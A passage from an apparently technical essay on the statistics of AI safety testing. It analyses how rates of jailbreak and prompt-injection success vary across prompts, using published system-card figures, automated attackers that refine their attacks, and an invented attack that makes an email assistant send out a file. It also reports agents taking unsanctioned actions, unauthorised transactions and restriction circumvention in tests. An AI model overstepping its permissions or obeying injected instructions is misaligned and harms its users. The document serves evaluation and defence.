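Here h is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the original model writes that exact response, and Q is the same probability for the altered model. A harmful response that the altered model is 2,000 times as likely to write as the original model counts as 1/2,000 of a success.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability p = 0.0001, and the altered model does so 20% of the time. Suppose also that every harmful response has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 responses, the altered model would produce about 100 harmful ones. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.0001. With the original model, 500 responses would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

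In practice, the weights vary, which reduces the saving. Angell and colleagues alter the model by weakening a pattern in its internal activity associated with refusing. If they weaken it too much, the altered model writes responses that the original would almost never give, and a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. They therefore mix in some of the original model's word probabilities, or return to the original model after the first part of the response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

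The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Importance sampling also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and invented facts, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. The comparison on harmful requests left out any request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries, so the smallest estimates, including one of 5 × 10^(−12), could not be checked this way.

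The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, RARETRAP, that needs only prompts and responses. It searches for increasingly severe behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. If three stages each keep one prompt in ten, the estimate is one prompt in 1,000. The paper applied RARETRAP to prompts that make a model use excessive resources, in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. RARETRAP estimates how common such prompts are, whereas importance sampling estimates p for a single prompt.

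### Forecasts without a line, and bounds without a forecast

Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on unseen queries, without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and the rest to a deployment set, and the forecasts were close to the observed results. But the paraphrases cover only 309 requests, so almost every request had paraphrases in both sets. The result is good evidence that the forecasts work for new wordings of known requests, but much weaker evidence that they work for new requests.

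This formula can't forecast queries with a higher p than any in the test. If none of 1,000 test queries has p above 0.5, F(0.5) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any n. Yet the true share of queries with p above 0.5 could be as high as 0.3%, in which case a deployment of 10,000 queries would contain about 30 of them. The line used by Jones and colleagues can extend the forecast beyond the test's highest p, but only by assuming the shape of the distribution there. Angell and colleagues suggest that their better estimates of p could improve those forecasts.

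Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that both methods give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. One remedy is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated level of confidence for a single prompt. With no successes in t attempts, the upper end of a 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/t), which is 17% after 20 attempts and 0.04% after 10,000. The lower end is zero until the first success, which may take an impractical number of attempts.

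Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities the model assigns to them. Each attempt produces only one response, so this total can't exceed the true p, however the researchers found the responses. The total is a certain lower bound only if the judge is right that the responses are harmful, and the true p may be much higher. A bound for one prompt also doesn't show how many other prompts are as bad.

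### The highest observed rate is usually too high

Picking out the prompt with the highest success rate also tends to pick out the luckiest. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts on each of 100 prompts, all with p = 0.05. The expected number of successes per prompt is one, and any single prompt has only a 1.6% chance of four or more. But with 100 prompts, the chance that at least one has four or more is

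1 − 0.984^100 ≈ 80%.

The top prompt will therefore usually show a success rate of 20% or higher, about four times its true p. The mean of the worst tenth will also be too high, at about 15% on average. About 36 prompts will show no successes, although none is safer than the rest.

Running more attempts on every prompt reduces the bias, but the remedy that needs the fewest attempts is to retest only the top prompts. The new attempts weren't used to select these prompts, so the new success rates are correct on average. In this example, the prompt that showed 20% would average 5% in the second round. The evaluator has to discard the first results for this estimate, since combining the two rounds would bring back part of the bias.

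When retesting isn't possible, shrinkage can help. It moves each prompt's observed rate towards the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), where w = B / (B + W/t).

B and W are again the between-prompt and within-prompt variances, and t is the number of attempts per prompt. If the prompts really differ, B is large, so w is close to 1 and the observed rates barely change. In the example, B is zero, so every estimate becomes 5%. The evaluator can estimate B from the repeated attempts using Tian and colleagues' method.

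The same result can therefore lead to different estimates in different tests. Four successes in 20 attempts give an estimate of 5% when all prompts are alike. If p instead follows the beta distribution from the earlier examples, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, w is 0.82 and the estimate is 18%.

Shrinkage can hide a real outlier, which is a drawback for safety work. Suppose 99 prompts have p = 0.05 and one has p = 0.9. With 20 attempts per prompt, the weight w is about 0.75, and if the bad prompt shows its true rate of 90%, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 69%. For an ordinary prompt that shows 20% by luck, the estimate is 16%, still three times its true p. The same weight shrinks the outlier too much and the ordinary prompt too little, while another 20 attempts on each would clearly separate them. Evaluators should therefore use shrinkage with care when deciding which prompts are dangerous, and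 retest those with the highest observed rates before ruling them out.

### A maximum depends on how far one searches

Even with perfect estimates of p, the maximum usually rises as the evaluator tries more prompts. In the forecasting example, the worst query has p = 0.01 among 1,000 queries and p = 0.13 among 100,000 for the same model. So a developer who tests more prompts will report a worse figure than a less careful competitor with an identical system.

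An evaluator searching for the worst prompt also has no obvious point at which to stop. Even after a long run without finding anything worse, the next kind of prompt might be much worse. A percentile or the mean of the worst tenth avoids part of this problem, because it settles towards a fixed value as more prompts are drawn from the same source, instead of continuing to rise. These measures still depend on the source, though, and an attacker may use prompts from elsewhere.

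An evaluator who wants the maximum can set a search budget in advance, based on what a realistic attacker could afford, and report it with the result. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide how to spend such a budget. They forecast whether many queries from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would find the query with the higher p. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

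A search can also be good at finding failures without showing how common they are. Jones and colleagues point out that a program that optimises prompts may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it searches the wrong prompts. RARETRAP addresses the first problem by defining a distribution of prompts before the search begins, so that its probabilities refer to that distribution.

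### Testing where a model passes half the time

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time, rather than its worst prompts. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), who propose the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that prompts at this boundary are the most informative. The method searches for the boundary separately for each model and places all models on a common scale of difficulty.

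The argument starts from the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

logit(p) = ability of the model − difficulty of the prompt.

Here p is the probability of passing, which for a harmful request means responding safely. One attempt gives an amount of information about the model's ability proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so one attempt at p = 0.5 gives as much information as about 25 attempts at p = 0.99. A fixed benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models improve and pass nearly everything. Wang and colleagues mention two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on one science benchmark but differed by more than 20 points on a harder one.

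They built their scale from the results of nine open models, with 40 attempts per prompt for each model. The prompts cover four areas: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look suspicious, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a false claim. When a new model falls outside the range of the scale, a search program combines basic requests with features that make them harder, such as a role-play scenario. It gives each combination a reward of

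1 − 2 × |observed pass rate − 0.5|,

which is highest at the boundary. The search therefore has a definite target and can stop when it has found enough prompts near 50%, unlike a search for the maximum.

The search generally found harder prompts for more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. However, the Rasch model's predicted pass rates for these prompts differed from the observed rates by about 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and area. Chance in 40 attempts would account for only about 8 points. A prompt that is hard for one model is evidently not always as hard for another of similar ability.

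That misfit matters to anyone who faces an adversary. Under the Rasch model, two systems with the same ability have the same p on every prompt. In reality, one may have a specific weakness that the other lacks. An attacker would look for that weakness, but an ability score, like an average, can hide it.

Jones and colleagues point out that the worst prompts often account for much of the risk, which is a reason to study those instead. A harmful request that the model refuses only half the time is a serious weakness, since an attacker needs two attempts on average. Prompts far from this 50% boundary also matter, because a persistent attacker can get past a model that refuses 99.9% of the time. But a search for boundary prompts gives such prompts almost no reward.

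Boundary testing works well for comparing models or checking whether an update has changed one, because small changes in ability are easiest to see on prompts with a pass rate near 50%. It can't show how often a system fails in deployment, because it deliberately selects those prompts. To decide whether to release a system, a developer would need p on prompts that resemble real use and a separate search by people or programs trying to break the system. The forecasts can't replace that search, because Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt their queries to the model's responses, and real attackers often do.

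## What developers and public institutes report

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model. These reports contain dozens of success rates in several formats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include most of these formats. Both cover prompt injection, which means hijacking an agent through instructions planted in material it reads.

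| Test | Published figure | Prompts and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, misuse of a coding agent | Averaged refusal rate | 49 prompts, ten runs each |
| Opus 4.5, misuse of a computer-using agent | Averaged refusal rate | 112 test cases |
| Opus 4.5, prompt injection while browsing | Averaged success rate | 100 attempts per environment |
| Opus 4.5, prompt injection while coding | One-attempt and any-of-200 rates | 200 attempts; number of scenarios not given |
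| GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection, Gray Swan's test | Any-of-k rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts | 1,810 attacks |

In the browsing test, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of individual attacks worked with its newest safeguards. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from a few percent to about 76%.

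In the coding-agent test, Anthropic ran each of the 49 malicious prompts ten times. With the extra instructions used in the released product, Opus 4.5 refused in 477 of 490 runs, or 97.35%. The 13 runs without a refusal could have come from thirteen different prompts or from only two, with one failing all ten times and the other three times. The any-of-10 rate, which is the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten runs, is therefore between 4% and 27%. As an estimate for similar prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.6 points if the failures came from thirteen prompts and 2.1 points if they came from two. Anthropic's per-prompt results would show how the failures were distributed, but the card gives only the average.

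OpenAI broke down results by type of harm when it tested agents in simulated office applications, on tasks designed to lead them into mistakes. Without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome 18.8% of the time overall. The rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 0.4% for circumventing restrictions. Astra's overall rate was 3.4%, with 6.8% for transactions and zero in four of the seven categories. The table doesn't give the number of tasks in each category. This matters most for the zeros, because the true rate could still be several percent if the test was small.

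### Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts

The security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The attacks came from an online arena where thousands of people try to break AI agents, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against several models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the results as a chart, and Willison (2025) transcribed it in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The "if equal" columns below show what the rates would be if every scenario had the same p and all attempts were independent.

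| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if equal | 100 attempts | 100, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |

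VentureBeat labelled the Opus 4.5 figures as coding results, although the same article attributes the 4.7% figure to ART, which tests agents that use tools. Anthropic's separate coding test gave much lower rates.

For Opus 4.5, the rate after ten attempts is fairly close to the equal-scenario figure, but the rate after 100 is 36 points below the corresponding figure. Unequal scenarios would explain this, since any spread in p lowers the any-of-k rate. Suppose 63% of scenarios have p = 7.5% and the other 37% have p = 0. The rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%, almost exactly the published figures. A beta distribution that matches the first two figures would reach about 85% after 100 attempts, so such a smooth spread fits badly. The figures fit equally well if 41% of scenarios have p = 0.1% and the rest have p = 7.9%, so the resistant scenarios may not be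 immune.

The shortfall could also arise because the attempts are not independent. Many of the attacks in Gray Swan's collection probably resemble one another, so when one fails on a scenario, similar ones are likely to fail too. If every scenario had p = 4.7%, but 100 attacks were equivalent to only about 21 independent ones, the rate after 100 attempts would also be 63%. The same calculation gives between 16 and 22 independent attacks for each of the five models. Overlap among the attacks would be expected to produce such similar values, although scenarios that are hard to attack in every model could also produce them. The published rates are therefore good evidence that the simple calculation fails, but weaker evidence that many scenarios have a success rate near zero.

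### An attacker that learns

Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts, had a success rate of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a 0.3% rate would give 45% within 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%, and the same calculation would give 75%.

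All the any-of-200 rates in the coding test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 scenarios. If so, the attacker broke four of them when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking. The 0.3% can't come from a single attempt on each of 40 scenarios, because one success would give 2.5%. It is probably an average over many attempts, perhaps all 8,000, which would mean about 24 successes in four scenarios.

Those four scenarios may have been weaker than the rest, but both published figures would be nearly the same if all 40 had been equally strong at the start and the attacker had learned from its successes. Suppose each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding an opening, and that once the attacker found one, it reused what it had learned and succeeded on about one in twenty of its remaining attempts. It would break about 9.5% of scenarios within 200 attempts and succeed on about 0.3% of all attempts.

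The effect of learning therefore depends on which attempts the one-attempt rate includes. If it includes only first attempts, an attacker that improves will push the any-of-200 rate above the result of the simple calculation. If it also includes later attempts, repeated successes in a few broken scenarios raise the one-attempt rate and make the any-of-200 rate look low by comparison. A record of each attempt, in order and by scenario, would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

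The computer-use results show why the one-attempt rate alone can mislead a buyer. Anthropic's safeguards lowered that rate from 14.2% to 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, but the any-of-200 rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The any-of-200 rates fit 14 scenarios, of which the attacker broke 12 without safeguards and 13 with them. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the safeguards protected any scenario against a persistent attacker.

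No attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the computer-use test. If the test had 14 scenarios, the Wilson interval for the share of similar scenarios that the attacker could break within 200 attempts still extends up to 22%.

### From a hundred attempts to fifteen

Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection (IPI), in which the malicious instructions come from outside material, not from the user. TechFeed, summarising Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly reached ART's limit. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor,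 Opus 4.8.

The 2.0% figure can't be the share of the 28 scenarios that were broken, because one scenario would be 3.6%. OpenAI describes its IPI figures as the probability of at least one success within k attempts, averaged across behaviours (the harmful actions an attacker wants). Anthropic's figures are presumably averages of the same kind.

Stopping at 15 attempts makes it harder to see how much the chance of success varies across scenarios. Suppose one of the 28 scenarios has a 5.6% chance of success per attempt and the other 27 have none. The average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% within 15, very close to the published results for Opus 5. If every scenario instead had a 0.15% chance, which also rounds to 0.2%, the rate within 15 attempts would be 2.2%. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the published figures, but after 100 attempts the rate would be 3.6%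 in the first case and 14% in the second.

Comparisons between companies need similar care. OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for Sol, according to Schneier. OpenAI's set had 1,810 attacks, so the two sets differ, and the tested versions or settings of Sol may differ too. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% shouldn't be ranked together, because the two companies' figures for nominally the same model are 7 points apart.

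OpenAI also runs its own prompt-injection tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and reports a single average for each model. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. At that average, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't exceed 15 times 0.21%, or about 3.2%. Gray Swan's 8.5% is higher, so its attacks must have been stronger or its scenarios harder.

The two tests rank OpenAI's models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates in the company's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, all GPT-5.6 models. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, Sol was the most robust of the three. Some attacks evidently work better on one model than on another, but a single average doesn't show which attacks.

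For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI plots how often Astra withstands all of n attempts as n increases. This rate is 100% minus the any-of-n rate, and the curve is much like those that He and colleagues recommend.

Anthropic's newer cards give more detail by type of software. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

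VentureBeat reports a one-attempt attack success rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.6, but the Shade attacker also keeps improving, so the tests in the two models' cards may have used attackers of different strength.

When the average success rate is zero, the observed rate is also zero in every tested scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a result that applies to Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share of similar scenarios that the same attackers could break would run from 0% to 2.9%. The interval would not cover other attackers or other software.

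### Two results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from repeated attempts at a single task. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts.

With only one task, the 30% directly estimates p for that task, since it doesn't average over different tasks. But ten runs give a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in five more runs would be 44% at the lower end of that interval and 99% at the upper end. A run that stopped at the first obstacle also counts the same as one that stopped just short of the goal. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on a second network.

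In another set of 122 runs, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. That is an average of 0.16 actions per run, and 8% of runs had at least one. A reader who saw only the average might assume that about 16% of runs had an unsanctioned action.

The 19 actions clearly clustered, occurring in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had fallen independently and at random, they would have landed in about 18 different runs, and almost never in as few as 10. Perhaps one unsanctioned action made the next more likely, or some runs involved a more tempting situation. The clustering also makes the standard error of the 0.16 at least a third larger than it would be for independent actions, because the runs contain only 10 separate incidents.

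Neither way of reporting the rate shows whether the ten runs were all on the same task. If they were, the developer could start by examining that task. If they were spread over many tasks, the tendency would be more general and probably harder to fix.

According to VentureBeat, a larger challenge run by the institute and Gray Swan collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The success rates were much lower, between 1.47% and 6.49% depending on the model. If the attacks were spread evenly across the models, even the best model failed about 1,200 times. Again, the rate doesn't show whether those failures involved a few goals that attackers tried repeatedly or nearly every goal in the challenge.

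### When the per-prompt results stay private

Without per-prompt results, outsiders can't calculate the between-prompt variance, find the prompts that fail most often, or make a paired comparison of two models. A new model with a lower average may have fixed twelve weak prompts but introduced two new ones, and a customer whose work resembles those two would be worse off after upgrading.

Reporting only a single average also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Anthropic used another language model to judge the browser attacks, and warns in its system card that this judge may produce false positives. If most of the recorded successes came from one environment, the judge might have misunderstood that environment, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that the successes were concentrated there.

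Developers may have good reasons to withhold the details. A list of attacks that nearly always work would help attackers, at least until the developer fixed the weaknesses. Published prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Some material, such as attacks that belong to a testing company, isn't the developer's to release. Some of OpenAI's tests use examples derived from user conversations, which raises privacy questions.

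Companies also have a commercial reason to publish only averages, because "2% within 15 attempts" sounds better than "one scenario fails more than half the time", even when both describe the same results. A company that published its worst scenarios would look less safe than competitors that published only averages, so no company has much incentive to go first.

Security, contamination and privacy are mainly reasons to withhold the text of the prompts and attacks, and are much weaker reasons to withhold anonymous counts. For the test of Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, Anthropic could state how many of the 49 prompts failed zero times, once, twice and so on up to ten, without revealing the content of any prompt.

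## Designing and reporting an evaluation that shows the variation

An evaluator can publish counts like these only after making several attempts on each prompt, so the evaluator has to decide before the test how to divide a limited number of attempts among the prompts.

### Dividing 1,000 attempts

Suppose the prompts come from a population like set C, with an average success rate of 20%, a between-prompt variance of 0.04 and a within-prompt variance of 0.12. The table applies the formula for the standard error of the population rate to four ways of using 1,000 attempts.

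| Design | Standard error of the average | What the results show about the spread of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1.3 points | Nothing |
| 500 prompts, twice each | 1.4 points | The between-prompt variance, with a standard error of about 0.009 |
| 100 prompts, ten times each | 2.3 points | The between-prompt variance, with a standard error of about 0.005, and some of the distribution's shape |
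| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 6.4 points | Each p to within about 10 points, but for only ten prompts |

With 1,000 attempts in total, attempting 1,000 prompts once each gives the most precise average but shows nothing about how the chance of success varies across prompts. Repeating prompts does show it, and attempting 500 prompts twice each makes the average only 0.1 points less precise, so an evaluator has little reason to attempt each prompt just once.

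Two attempts per prompt still can't distinguish set C from set D, which has the same mean and variance but no immune prompts. With ten attempts on each of 100 prompts, however, about 50 prompts would have no successes if the population resembled set C, and about 28 if it resembled set D.

The table also treats new prompts as free, and good ones rarely are. An expert may have to write each one and check that it really asks for something harmful. If a new prompt costs as much as c attempts, the most precise average for a given total cost comes from making about

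m = √(c × W / B)

attempts on each prompt, where W and B are the within-prompt and between-prompt variances. In this example W/B is 3. If a prompt costs as much as 30 attempts, m is about 9.5, so ten attempts per prompt is close to the best design even for someone who only wants the average.

### Repeating only some of the prompts

In a two-stage design, the evaluator attempts many prompts once and then repeats a subset. The simplest version picks the subset at random. For example, with 1,000 attempts in total, attempting 600 prompts once gives an average with a standard error of 1.6 points. The evaluator can then use the remaining 400 attempts to repeat 40 of those prompts, chosen at random, ten more times each. These repeats give an unbiased but rough estimate of how much the chance of success varies across prompts.

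Repeating only the prompts that succeeded the first time would overestimate the average success rate. Suppose the evaluator attempts 400 prompts from the set C population once, with about 80 successes and 320 failures. All 80 successful prompts have p = 0.4, so repeating only those would suggest an average of 40%, when the first attempts gave about 20%. It would also miss 120 prompts that have p = 0.4 but happened to fail on the first attempt.

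A better plan is to repeat a random sample from each group and weight the results by the size of the group. With 600 attempts left, the evaluator could make ten on each of 20 first-time successes and 40 first-time failures. The expected success rates in this second round are 40% for the first-time successes and 15% for the first-time failures. The weighted average is

(80 × 0.40 + 320 × 0.15) / 400 = 20%,

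which is correct. Without the weights, the 60 repeated prompts would average 23%.

### What zero successes can show

Many prompts will have no successes at all, and a report may list them as "0%". Suppose m independent attempts on one prompt all fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

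When m is large, this is close to −log(0.05)/m. Since −log(0.05) is 2.996, the limit is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |

After ten failures, p could be anywhere from zero to about 26%. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 31%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.) A prompt with p = 0.26 would almost certainly succeed within 20 more attempts. A report should give the number of attempts beside any 0% result, because ten failures are much weaker evidence of a low p than 1,000 failures.

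By the same calculation, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success to show that p is below 1% on a prompt, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A report on a whole test also needs to give the number of prompts. Suppose 1,000 attempts all fail. If each attempt used a different, randomly chosen prompt, the population rate is probably below 0.3%. If the test instead used ten prompts with 100 attempts each, the average chance of success on those ten is probably below 0.3%, but up to 26% of the prompts in the population could still produce a success within 100 attempts.

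Pooling the prompts that had no successes, and using the same attempts to estimate their average chance of success, is a mistake. Suppose each of 100 prompts has p = 0.05. After ten attempts on each, about 60 prompts will have no successes. With 600 failures in 600 attempts, the rule of three seems to give an upper limit of 0.5% for their average p, a tenth of the true value. The limit is wrong because the evaluator selected those prompts for their failures. Another ten attempts on each of the 60 would produce about 30 successes.

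If all 600 new attempts failed, the 0.5% limit would be valid for the average of the 60 prompts but not for each individual prompt. One prompt could still have a p well above 10% if the others were near zero.

### A sample report

The data below are invented. They describe a test of an AI office assistant that reads its user's email and calendar. An attack succeeds if instructions hidden in an email or calendar entry make the assistant send a file to a stranger.

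| Item | Content of the report |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the attack succeed on a random scenario from the developer's pool of 5,000? |
| Main test | 100 random scenarios, ten attempts on each, with the same attack text and a new response every time |
| Judge | A program that checks outgoing mail for the file |
| Averaged success rate | 16.0% (95% interval: 10% to 22% for the pool, 14.5% to 17.5% for these 100 scenarios) |
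| Any-of-10 rate | 38% (29% to 48% for the pool) |
| All-of-10 rate | 4% (2% to 10% for the pool) |
| Scenarios with p below 1% | About 50% (38% to 62% for the pool) |
| Most vulnerable scenarios | Six had nine or ten successes; in 20 new attempts on each, between 85% and 100% succeeded |
| Outside the test | Other attacks, reworded instructions, attackers who adapt to the assistant's responses |

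The report also gives the number of scenarios with each count of successes, as a histogram in table form. The last row shows roughly what to expect if every scenario had p = 16%.

| Successes in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 62 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| If every p were equal | 17 | 33 | 29 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

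The figure for scenarios with p below 1% needed a second stage, because ten failures are far too few to show that p is that low. The evaluator made 300 new attempts on each of 31 scenarios, a random half of the 62 with no successes. Every new attempt failed in 25 of them, and the other six had success rates of 3% to 14%. Doubling the 25 to account for all 62 scenarios gives 50 with p below 1%. The evaluator also made 300 new attempts on each of the eleven scenarios with a single success, in case that success was a fluke, and all eleven had rates above 3%.

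An ordinary report on the same test would give the attack's success rate as 16%, perhaps with a margin of error of 2.3 points. That margin is calculated as if the 1,000 attempts were independent draws from the pool, and it is less than half as wide as it should be.

Ten attempts broke 38% of scenarios in the test, but a reader who knew only the 16% average might assume 83%, which is the result if every p is equal. Twelve scenarios had six or more successes each, and together they account for 100 of the 160 successes in the main test. If the developer fixed those twelve completely and nothing else changed, the average on this set would fall to 6%.

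The ordinary report would also leave out the twelve or so scenarios that look safe after ten attempts but break within a few hundred. A customer who expects persistent attackers would want to know about them.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's main guidance on this kind of testing is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI published on 30 January 2026. It covers automated tests of language models and agents, from choosing objectives to reporting results, and was open for public comment until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited the draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)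 announced another draft for comment, on how much AI systems add to what people can do.

The draft of AI 800-2, as quoted in the comment from Princeton University, recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It names two sources of variation, the sampling of responses and the sampling of test items, and lists measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts as emerging practices.

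A developer could follow the advice on item-level results and still not show how p varies, because with one attempt per prompt those results are just a list of zeros and ones. The Princeton researchers therefore want reports to include the variance across runs for each task, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures were.

Reporting the within-prompt variances would be a clear improvement, but the number of successes on each prompt is more informative. The variance is 0.09 both for a prompt on which the model succeeds one time in ten and for one on which it succeeds nine times in ten, so a reader also needs the success rate to tell them apart.

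The International Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote its document for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It advises them to choose numbers of test items and trials that balance statistical power against budget, but doesn't recommend a split between the two. Evaluators who want enough power to compare averages will usually favour more prompts over more attempts, and so may end up with a design that doesn't show how the chance of success varies across prompts. The document also excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it gives little help with reporting a jailbreak test. AI 800-2 focuses on capabilities too, although the draft says many of its practices also apply to robustness.

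In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST calls a single number "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. In response, NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing, red-teaming and field trials. This provides more kinds of evidence, but the results of each can still be reported as an average.

### What researchers propose

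Maple and colleagues want papers on jailbreaks with adjustable settings to publish each setting's success rate along with the Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage. They note that papers comparing settings usually don't report which prompts each setting succeeded on, so readers can't calculate Union Coverage themselves.

That is a good reason to publish the verdicts themselves, which for their test of bijection learning would be a grid of 3,600 zeros and ones per model. Anyone with the grid could calculate all the proposed measures and check whether the same requests succeed under many settings. However, with only one run in each cell, even the full grid isn't enough to determine p for a particular request at a particular setting.

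*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends explicit definitions of success, equal response budgets, validated judges and cumulative failure rates under repeated attempts. A cumulative rate is an any-of-k rate, so it counts a scenario with one success the same as a scenario with ten. In the sample report, it would have revealed the 38% but not the twelve scenarios that usually succeed.

Two other proposals concern the first and last rows of the sample report. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to say whether a rate describes the tested items or a wider population, and to disclose the assumptions behind their intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to state their threat model, and their paper includes histograms of per-prompt success rates for Llama 2. None of these proposals covers the whole sample report, but they are compatible, and one data file with a row for each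 attempt would satisfy most of them.

### Cost

Repeated attempts cost money, especially for agents that may work on a task for hours. Maple and colleagues reply that researchers usually run several settings anyway to choose one, so reporting them all takes only a little more analysis. That answer works for results that already exist, but it is weaker for someone who made one attempt per prompt and would have to run the test again.

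The number of extra attempts needed depends mostly on the claim. The sample report used 13,720 attempts, of which 12,600 went into estimating how many scenarios have p below 1%. An evaluator who can't run that many could leave that row out or use a threshold of 10%, for which 29 consecutive failures are enough. The histogram, the any-of-10 rate and the all-of-10 rate come from the first 1,000 attempts.

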